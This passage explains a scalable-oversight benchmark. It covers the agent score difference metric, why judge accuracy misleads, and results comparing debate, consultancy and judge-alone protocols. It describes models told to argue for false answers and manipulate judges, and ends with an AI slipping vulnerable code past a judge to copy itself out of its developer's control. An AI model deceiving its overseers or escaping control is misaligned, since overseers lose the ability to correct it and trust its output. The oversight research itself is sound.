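Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving while the judge's verdicts got worse. Even a proposer that will probably lose gets more reward on average from a correct solution, as long as the judge is somewhat more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. Almost every story experiment measures judge accuracy, which would have made this training run look like a failure.

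Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target. In their example protocol, OpenTrust, an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the AI is usually right, the judge will be very accurate. But the AI would get the same reward for a lie, so training on the judge's verdicts gives it no reason to be honest.

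Their alternative is the agent score difference. To calculate it, they run the protocol twice for each question, with the AI arguing for the true answer and then for the false one. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer in the first run, and *p*𝒻 the probability that the judge gives to the false answer in the second. Then

ASD = log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero however accurate the judge is. The two probabilities need not sum to 1, because they come from separate runs. In a debate where identical debaters write simultaneously, both runs produce the same kind of transcript, and the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge.

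This argument is stronger against studies of open consultancy than against studies of assigned consultancy, because in the open form the judge's accuracy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. For the assigned form, suppose half the consultants are right, and a judge accepts 96 percent of the right ones and 88 percent of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is (96 + 12) / 2 = 54 percent, and the advantage of being right is 96 − 88 = 8 percentage points. With an even split, that advantage is always twice the accuracy minus 100, so both measures rank judges in the same order.

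With this measure, a judge who answers alone can serve as the baseline even when the text is hidden, because one can treat the AI as earning a reward for agreeing with what the judge already believes. If a judge who can't see the text is split evenly between two answers, the AI earns no more for the true answer than for the false one, so any protocol that favours the true answer is an improvement.

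Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the stronger models arguing before it also had a calculator, so the gap was one of ability and tools. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. On this scale the difference runs from −2 to 2:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
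|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate does much better than consultancy but only slightly better than the judge answering alone. The judge gives the true answer an average probability of about 81 percent when answering alone and 85 or 86 percent after a simultaneous debate.

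Consultancy also did far worse than a single argument without any conversation. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. Differences in the instructions may have contributed. Consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that the truth of their arguments didn't matter, while the models giving a single argument received milder instructions.

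The measure depends on models arguing for the false answer when told to, and a model that deceives on instruction may do it less skilfully than one that has learned to deceive through training. An average score can also hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past a judge could let an AI copy itself out of its developer's control.
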